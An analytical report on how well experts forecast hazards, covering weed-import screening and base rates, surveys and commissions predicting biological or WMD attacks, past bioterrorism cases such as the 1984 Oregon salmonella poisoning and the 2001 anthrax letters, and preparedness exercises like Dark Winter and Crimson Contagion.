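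Experiments can sometimes reveal hazards that a literature search would miss. Researchers can plant "sentinel" trees in a region whose microbes are poorly known and watch what attacks them, or check plants in the exporting country before shipment. The sentinel nursery study, for example, looked for fungi on Chinese woody plants commonly exported to Europe. This approach can reveal a hazard with no history of invasion, but only among the trees and places researchers choose to test.

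### Screening plants before import

Officials can more easily judge plant species before they enter a country, because people bring most of them in on purpose. Lonsdale cites an estimate that 67% of the plant species naturalised in Australia (those that now persist in the wild without help) came as ornamentals or for agriculture.

Australia screens plants with a weed risk assessment, a set of 49 questions about a plant's preferred climate, biology and record as a weed elsewhere. The answers add up to a score. The Australian Department of Agriculture accepts plants that score below 1 and rejects those that score above 6. It keeps out plants with scores in between until they have been evaluated further.

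Published tests can make the system look more accurate than it is. Its designer, Paul Pheloung, tested it on 370 species already present in Australia. It accepted none of the serious weeds and rejected only 7% of the harmless plants, but it put many plants in the middle category. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith 1999) re-examined the test and found that the system had correctly identified only 54% of the harmless plants.

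*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) averaged the results of tests in places such as Hawaii, Florida and the Czech Republic. The system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. Some tests included a second round of questions for undecided cases, which Gordon said in a talk the same year cut the undecided share from 27% to 10% (*Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, 2008).

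Lonsdale, who supervised Smith's thesis, thinks that such tests can make the system look more accurate than it is. Researchers may test a questionnaire on species from the same set they used to design it, and the people scoring a plant may already know that it is a weed. They may also describe the plant as it grows where it has invaded, whereas an official would have to judge it from its native range, where pests and diseases hold it back.

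Accuracy also varied between plant families. Smith found that the system caught 95% of the weeds in the daisy family but cleared none of the harmless plants. The test included only a few harmless species from that family, but the result suggests that the system was partly identifying a troublesome family rather than individual troublesome plants.

The questionnaire also relies heavily on history. *How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) applied it to 115 species of pine, using their records in New Zealand and Britain. The scores helped to predict which pines would become naturalised, but only when the assessor knew whether they had already naturalised elsewhere. Even with that information, the scores did not predict which pines would spread.

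### Why most of the alarms are false

Even if the figures of 90% and 70% are right, most of the plants the system stops would have been harmless, because few imported plants become weeds. Smith describes a rule of thumb, the tens rule, that about a tenth of imported species reach the wild, a tenth of those establish populations, and a tenth of those become pests, which is about one in every 1,000 imports. Plants imported deliberately succeed more often because people look after them, and Smith puts the likely base rate for them at between 2% and 5.6%.

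At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 proposed imports would include 20 invaders and 980 harmless plants.

| | Invaders | Harmless plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Cleared | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system catches 18 of the 20 invaders, but it also stops 30% of the harmless plants, which is 294. Only 18 of its 312 alarms are right, or about 6%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of invaders caught and *c* the share of harmless plants cleared:

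share of alarms that are right = *bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

With a base rate of 5.6%, the share of rejected plants that are really weeds rises to 15%. In Pheloung's test, 77% of the species were weeds, and at that base rate the same formula gives 91%. A system can therefore do very well in a test where most species are weeds and still reject mostly harmless plants at the border. Smith worked through a similar case in which the system was 85% accurate for both weeds and harmless plants, and 17 of the 164 plants it rejected were really weeds. At a base rate of 2%, accuracy would have to exceed 98% for more than half of the rejections to be right.

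The screening is still informative. Of the 688 plants it clears, only two are invaders, or 0.3%. A plant it stops is about 20 times as likely to be an invader as one it clears.

The 6% figure also slightly understates how often the system's alarms are right, because it counts plants held for further evaluation as alarms, along with those rejected. If officials held a third of the 294 harmless plants for evaluation and rejected all 18 invaders, about 8% of the outright rejections would be correct. A higher score is also stronger evidence that a plant is a weed. If about one import in 20 is a weed, a plant with a score of 1 has about a 2% chance of being one and a plant with a score of 5 has about a 6% chance, and the chance rises steeply at higher scores.

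### Can false alarms be worth the cost?

In the example, officials turn away about 16 harmless plants for every invader they stop (294 ÷ 18). Leaving aside the cost of screening, the policy is worthwhile if the damage from an average invader is more than about 16 times the value of an average harmless plant.

That requirement may be easy to meet. Smith cites figures showing that weeds cost Australian agriculture more than $3.3 billion a year and that about 1,100 naturalised plants are listed as weeds. The average is roughly $3 million a year per plant, although a few species surely account for much of the total. Many of the plants that importers want also turn out to have little value. Of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia for pasture, 13% became weeds and 96% served no useful purpose.

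Lodge, Keller and Finnoff found that Australia's screening produced a net economic benefit, according to the University of Notre Dame's *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs*. They used low estimates of the damage from invasive species and high estimates of the value of ornamental plants, so the true benefit could be larger. The University of Georgia's *Screening horticultural imports* describes a later model in which the net benefit was $80,000 to $140,000 or more for each species assessed.

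The review *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?* disagrees, concluding that the accuracy of such systems is usually too low, given how rare weeds are, even after taking costs and benefits into account. It also cited biases in expert judgement and the difficulty of objectively measuring the harm a weed does.

Much of this disagreement is about the numbers in the calculation. The Notre Dame account puts the Australian system's accuracy at nearly 90%, but tests of the kind Lonsdale criticises may have overstated it. If the system caught only 70% of invaders and cleared only half of the harmless plants, officials would turn away 35 harmless plants for each invader they stopped. Screening could still be worthwhile, but only if the average invader did more than 35 times as much damage as a harmless plant was worth. The economic argument is therefore a good reason to tolerate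 many false alarms when the harm is large and what is refused is worth little, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

### What made an invader predictable

An invader was easier to predict if:

- it had appeared in the country before, or already lived in several nearby countries;
- it had a record of invasion or harm elsewhere;
- it travelled by a busy route that experts already knew about.

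An invader was harder to predict if:

- nobody had recorded it outside its native range;
- it came from a region or a trade that had only recently opened up;
- scientists had not described it, or had mistaken it for something harmless;
- it became dangerous only when it met a host that was new to it.

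## How accurate were expert judgements of biological attack?

Experts have warned several times that terrorists might well carry out a major biological attack within five or ten years, and each period has passed without one. Smaller attacks have occurred, such as the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Forecasts of a major attack are harder to score than the British species list, because a scorer has to decide how much weight to give the absence of an attack.

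### The Lugar Survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, the Republican chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons and national security. He wanted more effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Replies came from 85 people, including two former US defence secretaries. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) wrote that he had picked people whose opinions he valued, from both the left and the right, and had left out officials then serving in the administration. He cautioned that the survey was not a scientific poll.

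The respondents gave their probabilities for four kinds of attack. A radiological attack uses a "dirty bomb" to scatter radioactive material.

| Type of attack | Five years: mean | Five years: median | Ten years: mean | Ten years: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

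The mean estimate of the risk of a biological attack within five years was about 20%, almost twice the median of 10%, because a few very high answers pulled it up. An official could have correctly cited the survey for either figure. Of the 83 people who answered, three put the five-year risk at zero and three put it above 75%. Over ten years, the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

The question was also vague. It concerned a "major" biological attack with "numerous fatalities" but gave no minimum number of deaths, so two scorers could disagree about whether an attack that killed 15 people counted.

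Lugar put the combined risk of any such attack at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten, but did not show how he reached these figures. Combining the four medians as if the risks were independent gives 48% and 67%, so he may have done something similar, although he warned that the risks are not independent.

### The 2024 review

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They wrote that none of the four kinds of attack had occurred since 2005 and judged the experts' predictions poor.

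The reviewers also found a suspicious cluster of answers between 50% and 59%. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12.3% of answers were in this band, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Lugar's charts don't show exact answers, but the reviewers think many people wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and here each such answer raised the mean.

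Other writers mostly used the survey's numbers without questioning them. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and classed 105 of them as uncritical. That label is slightly harsh, since 15 of these raised doubts before using the figures, but the other 90 gave no caveat. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific results, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A 2005 paper by Pinker, included in the list of citations published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), turned the survey's worldwide estimates into probabilities of an attack on the United States.

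### How much does a quiet period prove?

If each period has an independent chance *p* of an attack, the chance of *n* periods in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the survey's means.

| Type of attack | Chance of three quiet five-year periods | Chance of one quiet decade |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 58% | 71% |
| Biological | 52% | 67% |
| Chemical | 51% | 70% |
| Radiological | 39% | 60% |
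| All four, if independent | 6% | 20% |

Even if the experts' mean for a biological attack was exactly right, there was a 52% chance of seeing no attack in 15 years. Booker and colleagues treated the mean as an average number of attacks per period, which gives a slightly different figure of 55%. (Their table has 53%. It also has 82% for a decade without a chemical attack and for a decade without a radiological attack, but their formula gives 74% and 67%.) They compared results of about 50% with flipping a coin, but this misreads the calculation, which gives the chance of no attack in 15 years if the forecast was right, not the chance that the forecast was right.

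The three-period test also assumes that the risk stayed the same over 15 years, because the experts gave probabilities only for the first five years and the first ten. Their ten-year forecast implied a 67% chance of no major biological attack in that decade.

Refuting a forecast like this would take many decades without an attack. If the chance of an attack is 19.7% every five years, the chance of seeing none falls below 5% only after 70 years. At the median of 10%, it takes 145 years.

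An expert who answers 10% expects no attack nine times out of ten, but Booker and colleagues also compared their results with the share of experts who had answered 0%, as if only those experts had been correct. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, made a similar mistake in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), where he wrote that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. The experts' mean estimates imply a 39% chance of five years without any of the four kinds of attack.

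Quiet periods are more useful for comparing forecasters who disagree strongly. Three quiet periods in a row have a 73% chance of occurring if the true risk is 10% per period, but less than a 2% chance if it is 75%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most alarmed respondents' estimates, at least if they thought the risk would last. Lugar promised not to attribute individual answers, so outsiders can't tell who these respondents were or whether they had anything in common.

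### Did all four kinds of attack really fail to occur?

The strongest statistical evidence against the panel is the 6% chance that none of the four kinds of attack would occur in 15 years. That figure depends on the four risks being independent, and they probably are not. A terrorist group that wants one of these weapons may want the others too, and the same police work may stop all of them. If the risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of 15 years without an attack would be 39%, the same as for radiological attacks alone. The true figure is probably between 6% and 39%.

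It also depends on there having been no chemical attack, which is debatable. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq attached chlorine tanks to truck bombs. The bombings killed dozens of people, mostly through the explosions, and the gas made hundreds ill. Islamic State later used chlorine and sulphur mustard in Iraq and Syria, with few deaths. The 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, but Lugar had asked only about attacks by terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army.

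The panel's accuracy depends largely on whether the Iraqi bombings count as a major chemical attack. The four means add up to the number of weapon types the panel expected to see used, 0.8 in five years and 1.3 in ten. If the bombings count, the actual number was one in both periods, and the panel's averages look about right. If they don't, the number was zero and the panel looks too pessimistic. Lugar's wording leaves unclear whether the chemical itself has to cause the deaths.

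Lugar's survey also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the answers are better evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. Of the 77 people who answered for the next ten years, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states. For the next twenty years, 60 of 63 expected at least two, and the typical answer was six. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and no other country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons in the 20 years after the survey.

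Lugar described the experts' five- and ten-year answers about new nuclear states as extremely consistent, so they agreed more on this question than on biological attacks. Nearly all of them were wrong over the longer periods. Forecasting what governments will do differs from forecasting terrorism, so this result doesn't show that their estimates for biological attack were too high by the same amount. But it does make it more likely that the experts tended to overestimate threats in general.

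### The warning for 2013

The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by Congress, made a bolder forecast three years later in *World at Risk* (2008). Its nine members wrote that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. They thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. Their staff had interviewed more than 250 officials and other experts.

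No mass-casualty biological attack or nuclear attack followed. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) had restated the forecast in stronger terms, expecting an attack "within a very few years" that would fundamentally change life in the world's democracies. In 2013 someone posted a letter containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Obama, but it injured nobody and clearly falls short of that description. A lenient scorer might still count it under the original forecast, which set no minimum number of deaths.

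The forecast applied only if the world failed to act decisively, so the commissioners could say that it had acted in time. Their own report card makes that defence difficult. In January 2010 they gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had continued to grow. To defend the forecast, they would have to argue that governments changed course in the remaining four years and so prevented an attack. Plots that the police broke up would be evidence for this, as destroyed nests were in the case of the yellow-legged hornet.

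A single failed forecast of just over 50% is still weak evidence, because such forecasts should fail almost half the time, and a longer series would be more informative. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* notes that one commissioner, Graham Allison, warned in 1995 that there was every reason to expect nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade if governments did not act. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on the United States within ten years more likely than not, and in 2006 he repeated the forecast, again giving ten years.

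Allison had also answered Lugar's survey, so the survey and the commission's warning aren't fully independent opinions. The endorsement by the Director of National Intelligence, which the commissioners cited in 2010, isn't fully independent either if he relied on the same evidence and advisers.

The Cato Institute's main complaint was that the commissioners never explained how they arrived at "more likely than not". In 2010 the commissioners gave four reasons: terrorists were seeking such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, terrorist groups had the reach and organisation to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are sensible reasons to worry, but they are equally compatible with a 5% chance and a 60% chance.

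The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) argued for a lower estimate. It said that practice scenarios often used unrealistic figures for how diseases behave and ignored how hard it is to organise an attack. It pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to make biological weapons. It also argued that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had apparently come from a US defence laboratory with far better facilities than terrorists could build. The absence of an attack by 2013 fits the critics' view slightly better than the commission's. The critics' stronger contribution was to identify that the commission had treated organising and carrying out an attack as too easy.

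*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes how policymakers emphasised mass-casualty attacks although little research had examined who the attackers might be and what they would want. An expert on pathogens can judge what a pathogen would do once released but may know no more than anyone else about whether a particular group would choose to release it.

### Disagreement and selection

A Delphi panel might do better because its members can revise their answers. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* with 59 US experts in fields such as biology, public health and counterterrorism. Over two anonymous rounds, the experts estimated, among other things, how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years.

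The experts still disagreed widely at the end, Boddie (2015) reported in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a talk to members of the treaty that bans biological weapons. However, they judged attacks by states to be significantly less likely than attacks by other groups. Most (51 of 59) also thought there was a "red line" that research into biological threats should not cross, but few said where it was.

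No large-scale biological attack is known to have occurred in the ten-year period, which ended in 2025. This favours the panel's optimists over its pessimists. But the experts' opinions were spread so widely that some of them would have been close to right whatever happened, and a government would have needed to know in advance which experts to believe.

Self-selection may also bias such panels towards high estimates. Krepon quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that the people interested in these questions are the ones inclined to worry about them. Someone who thinks biological terrorism is very unlikely has little reason to make a career of studying it. This would raise a panel's average estimate even if every member answered honestly, and adding more experts who had selected themselves in the same way would not correct it.

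Agreement among experts is also not a reliable sign of accuracy. Cieslak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the dirty dozen*, asked 12 groups of biodefence experts in six NATO countries to score disease agents on 12 features, such as how easily a disease spreads and whether a treatment exists. The groups agreed more about familiar threats, as one would expect of people who had read the same literature. But anthrax's total score ranked it as less threatening than many other agents, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that this was an error caused by giving every feature equal weight.

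Forecasters can start from a base rate, but for biological attacks that rate depends on which events they count. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, which suggests about a 20% chance of such an event per year. Most of these occurred before the treaty banning the weapons, and the countries responsible no longer have such programmes. No terrorist group is known to have killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, so the base rate for attacks of that kind is zero.

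In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by Williams, 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 80 experts also argued over whether to include failed and suspected attacks when counting past ones. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, so their starting estimate for most kinds of biological attack was zero. Some then raised their estimates because technology was making pathogens easier to create, while others kept them low because attackers have simpler ways to kill people.

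Biological-risk experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to harm, such as a terrorist attack, but very different ones for the most remote outcome, human extinction. The median expert put the chance that a pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 at about 1%, roughly 80 times the superforecasters' median. However, only seven of these experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on extinction risks. Superforecasters' reputation rests mainly on questions that resolve within a few years, so their record doesn't show which group is right about 2100.

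### Adversaries who adapt

In its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to replace broad impressions with a detailed model. The assessment ranked 28 disease agents, 27 natural and one engineered, to help the government decide what to prepare for. The model was an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps such as choosing a target, choosing an agent and obtaining it. Dozens of experts gave a probability for each step, and analysts multiplied the probabilities along each branch. Other models then estimated how many people would fall ill.

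The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its assessment of bioterrorism risk. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who had served on the review committee, wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that even for anthrax the disease models needed values that nobody had measured. The analysts had to fill the gaps with assumptions, which made the results look more precise than they were.

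Their most important objection was that the experts had estimated what terrorists would do the way engineers estimate the chance of an earthquake. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can respond to stronger defences by choosing a weaker target.

A model that gives attackers' choices fixed probabilities can overstate the benefit of a defence. Suppose attackers have a 60% chance of choosing agent A and a 40% chance of choosing agent B, and an attack with either would kill 1,000 people. The government then buys a vaccine that cuts the deaths from A to 100. With fixed probabilities, the expected deaths per attack fall from 1,000 to 460 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1,000). But if the attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to B, an attack still kills 1,000. The vaccine may still be worth buying, because B may be harder to obtain.

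Parnell and colleagues also argued that multiplying many small probabilities makes serious threats look negligible. Before September 11, 2001, experts would have given a very low probability to an attack on the World Trade Center with airliners, and so ranked it as a minor risk. This objection is weaker, because although any one detailed plan is unlikely, adding up the probabilities of all possible plans gives the correct total if those probabilities are right. The multiplication misleads people who look at each plan separately, or who forget that attackers search for the plan most likely to succeed.

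The committee proposed three alternatives that calculate the attacker's best choice instead of asking experts to guess it. The first models each side's actions as decisions and treats only things such as the spread of disease as random. The second models the defender investing, the attacker responding to the visible defences, and the defender then reacting to the attack. The third uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and varies the consequences at random because they are uncertain.

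These methods would account for the switch from A to B, but they need assumptions about what attackers want, know and can do, and real groups don't always choose well. Aum Shinrikyo put effort into biological weapons that it could not make work. A model that assumes a perfectly rational attacker would be useful for finding weak points in a defence but could still be wrong about what a real group will do.

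The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions. Parnell and colleagues wrote that the changes in the 2008 version did not alter their criticisms. The 2006 assessment was originally secret, and only parts of it were declassified for the review, so outsiders could not have scored its ranking properly even if there had been enough attacks to compare it with.

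### Scans of bioengineering

Other experts have looked for new issues in biology without assigning them probabilities. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle and colleagues (2017) cut 70 candidates to 20 through rounds of scoring and discussion, much as Sutherland's panels do for wildlife. Kemp and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. Both lists mix benefits with threats. The first includes using engineered organisms to make illegal drugs, and the second, malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain.

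Nobody appears to have scored either list for accuracy. The organisers grouped the issues by when they might matter, and the nearest group was due within five years, so someone could already check the earliest entries. The check would depend on opinion, as the review of Sutherland's scan did, and it would be weak evidence of how well experts anticipate attacks, because few of the entries concern deliberate harm.

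*Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, will be easier to score because it specifies a kind of weapon, a number of victims and a deadline. Together, 160 forecasters have put the chance at 25%. If no such attack occurs, that single result will be only weak evidence against their forecast.

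## Which biological misuses were missed, and did red teams find them?

Another way to test forecasters is to start from an attack and ask who had expected it. Three cases are well documented: a mass food poisoning in Oregon in 1984, a Japanese cult's failed attacks in the early 1990s, and the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Oregon, 1984

In September and October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, fell ill with salmonella spread by members of a nearby religious commune. The members hoped to keep local voters at home and win a county election. Most of the people who fell ill had eaten at 10 of the town's 36 restaurants, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Health officials first blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. The attack came to light a year later, after the commune's leader accused his own aides.

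Some clues had suggested a deliberate attack. The same strain turned up in different foods at different restaurants, which a single bad delivery could not easily explain. The county clerk who had refused to register thousands of the commune's voters was among those who fell ill. But American planners preparing for biological attacks were thinking mostly of the Soviet Union, and a local group with a local political aim did not match the threat they expected.

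Forecasters who rank threats by deadliness would probably have overlooked this one anyway. The attackers wanted to make people ill for a short time, not to kill them, according to the review *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. The poisoning put 45 people in hospital and killed nobody. The review leaves it out of its main count because experts do not regard the bacterium as a potential weapon of war.

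### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995

Members of Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to attack Tokyo with biological agents. They had a laboratory by 1990, according to *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 1999 account of the group, but their attacks apparently harmed nobody, and the authorities did not realise they had happened.

The authorities came close to discovering the cult's biological programme in the summer of 1993. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* describes how people living near the cult's headquarters complained of foul smells, with 118 complaints on July 1 alone. When members refused to let officials inspect the building, the officials checked the surroundings, took air samples and found no obvious health risk beyond the smell. The police already suspected the cult of abducting opponents and escaped members, but they lacked strong evidence and had not restricted it. Nobody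 connected these suspicions with the physical signs of an attack. The biological programme became widely known only after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Later forecasters may have learned the wrong lesson from the subway attack. Lakoff recounts in *Unprepared* that American advocates of stronger biological defences cited it as a sign that a mass biological attack was plausible, but sarin is a chemical weapon. The cult's failed biological programme was better evidence of how difficult such an attack would be.

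### The anthrax letters, 2001

Officials came much closer to anticipating the anthrax letters. At a workshop in August 1998, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had begun planning for an anthrax attack. Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002), in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*, credit that workshop with two investments that proved essential: a national network of laboratories, which tested more than 121,700 specimens for anthrax, and a national stockpile, which supplied 3.75 million antibiotic tablets.

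The experts were less accurate about the method. They had thought it unlikely that terrorists could make a powder that would seriously endanger many people when sent in an envelope. After the first letters arrived, officials also misjudged who was at risk. No postal workers had fallen ill in Florida or New York, so officials did not recognise the danger at a Washington sorting centre in time. Four workers there became ill, and two of them died. Perkins and colleagues point out that the risk from a natural disease generally stays the same once people understand it, whereas an attacker can change the risk from one attack to the next.

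Forecasters had also focused on a different kind of attacker. In 1999 a US commission on national security warned that the most serious threat might be surprise attacks on American cities by groups using genetically engineered pathogens, according to extracts published by the Acronym Institute. Experts consulted by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, were more sceptical. According to GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), terrorists outside a state-run laboratory would face "extraordinary challenges" in causing mass casualties with a biological weapon.

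The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and that he acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources.

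If the Justice Department is right, the attacker was an insider, though GAO's experts may have been correct about how hard the task was for outsiders. Anyone reassured by their judgement would have overlooked the people who already had the skills and materials. In October 1999 GAO reported that intelligence agencies had estimated the threat from foreign terrorists but had no comparable estimate for domestic ones, and it recommended that the FBI produce one. GAO was right to point out this gap two years before the anthrax letters, although a general estimate of domestic threats might still have missed laboratory staff.

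### The mousepox experiment

Research with no harmful purpose can also produce dangerous surprises. In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse populations published an experiment on mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. Their modified virus unexpectedly killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes the resulting concern that someone might use the same approach to make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

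Nobody is known to have misused the result, so it does not count as a missed misuse. But a panel listing threats in 2000 would probably have left it out, because even the scientists doing the work did not foresee it. British experts listing threats in 1990 would have had a similar problem with ash dieback.

### Three kinds of failure

Forecasting can fail because nobody imagined the threat, because experts imagined it but were wrong about who would carry it out or at what scale, or because they foresaw it and nobody acted.

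| Case | What people expected | What they missed | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 1984 | Attacks by hostile states | A local group trying to win an election | Not imagined |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1993 | Abductions | A biological weapons programme | Not imagined |
| Mousepox, 2001 (no known misuse) | A way to control mice | A virus that overcame vaccination | Not imagined |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | An anthrax attack, probably by terrorists | A small attack, probably by a government scientist | Wrong actor and scale |

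These labels depend on how broadly a scorer describes the threat. By 1984 somebody had surely imagined that a group might poison food, but probably not that a commune would do it to win a county election. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A more varied panel may think of more threats, but it can't help officials who ignore a warning they already have. None of the four cases is clearly an ignored warning, and the best example of one is the COVID-19 pandemic, which is not known to have been a misuse.

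Three attacks are far too few to give a reliable miss rate. If the anthrax letters count as forecast, the experts missed two of the three attacks, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 99%. If the letters count as a miss, the interval is 29% to 100%. Even these intervals are unreliable, because they are calculated as if the three attacks were a random sample rather than the famous ones.

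Longer lists of incidents exist, but they don't solve the problem. One list cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* has 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the anthrax letters, killed anyone. Many events in such lists are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The review *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, which is fewer incidents over a longer period, so the lists must use different definitions. Someone would also have to check whether anyone had forecast each incident.

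### Dark Winter

Governments also prepare for attacks by rehearsing them. On June 22 and 23, 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base to play the US National Security Council during a smallpox attack. In the scenario, described in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the disease spread to 25 states and 15 other countries in 13 days. By the end, the vaccine had run out, more than 1,000 people had died, and the players expected another 5,000 deaths within weeks.

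Someone mailed the first anthrax letters less than three months after the exercise, but the real attack was very different from the scenario. Unlike the smallpox in the exercise, anthrax generally does not spread from person to person. The letters killed five people, compared with thousands in the scenario, and the attacker was probably an American scientist.

The exercise's designers wanted to convince officials that the threat was serious, not to predict the most likely attack. They studied 34 European outbreaks of smallpox and used the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff explains that they chose this rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. No decision by the players could have prevented the disaster. Donald Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre that helped to design the exercise, had said in 1999 that an attack was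 unlikely but would be a catastrophe.

Dark Winter also had no red team, whereas some players in the RAND Corporation's Cold War exercises took the enemy's side. With nobody playing the attacker, Dark Winter's participants could not learn how an intelligent adversary might respond to their decisions.

Dark Winter was better at showing weaknesses in the response, though it publicised known problems more than it discovered new ones. The organisers concluded that hospitals, public health agencies and vaccine makers could not handle a sudden surge in demand, and that different levels of government worked together badly. But biodefence specialists had identified the main weaknesses beforehand and built the scenario around them, and the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine.

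Publicity can still be valuable if it leads to action. Government spending on biological defence rose sharply after the Dark Winter exercise, but the anthrax letters followed so soon that nobody can separate the effects of the two. *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) judged that, despite the extra money, the United States had not learned Dark Winter's lessons by the Ebola crisis of 2014–2016.

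### Crimson Contagion

A later exercise came much closer to what followed. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of influenza out of China and it spread around the world. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives the scenario's US forecast as 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 five months later, and the disease has since killed more than a million people there.

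The match is less impressive given how many exercises there were. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019, and agencies could describe the scenarios for 71 of them.

| Scenario | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on people | 24 |
| Natural influenza | 22 |
| Other natural disease in people | 13 |
| Disease in animals or plants | 12 |

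With so many scenarios, at least one was likely to resemble the next pandemic. Crimson Contagion also simulated the wrong kind of disease, since it used an influenza virus and COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus. The exercise's planners chose a scenario to rehearse and gave no probability that it would occur.

Crimson Contagion was far better at exposing weaknesses. HHS found that it lacked the money and legal authority to lead a national response, and that participants were unsure who was responsible for what. The country also lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough vaccines, masks and other supplies, and it could not import enough because every country would want the same goods at once. GAO found similar problems with coordination, information and supplies in the early response to COVID-19.

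HHS officials told GAO that they had not been able to address the findings because they were responding to the pandemic. That is a reasonable excuse for this exercise, whose final report came out in January 2020, but a poor one for not fixing problems found in the previous decade. GAO examined 19 reports written after exercises and real outbreaks, including Crimson Contagion, and found 155 problems that involved more than one department, 106 of them about coordinating the response or sharing information. A 2015 anthrax exercise found that the government could not cope with a surge in demand, 14 years after Dark Winter's organisers reached the same conclusion about hospitals and vaccine makers.

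Some of these findings deserve little credit as forecasts. Coordination could be better in almost any emergency, so a warning about confusion is nearly certain to come true. The warning about masks is more impressive because it was about a specific product and included the reason it would run short. Such a warning can be useful even when the scenario is wrong, since a mask shortage matters in an outbreak of either influenza or a coronavirus.

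### Testing the screening of DNA orders

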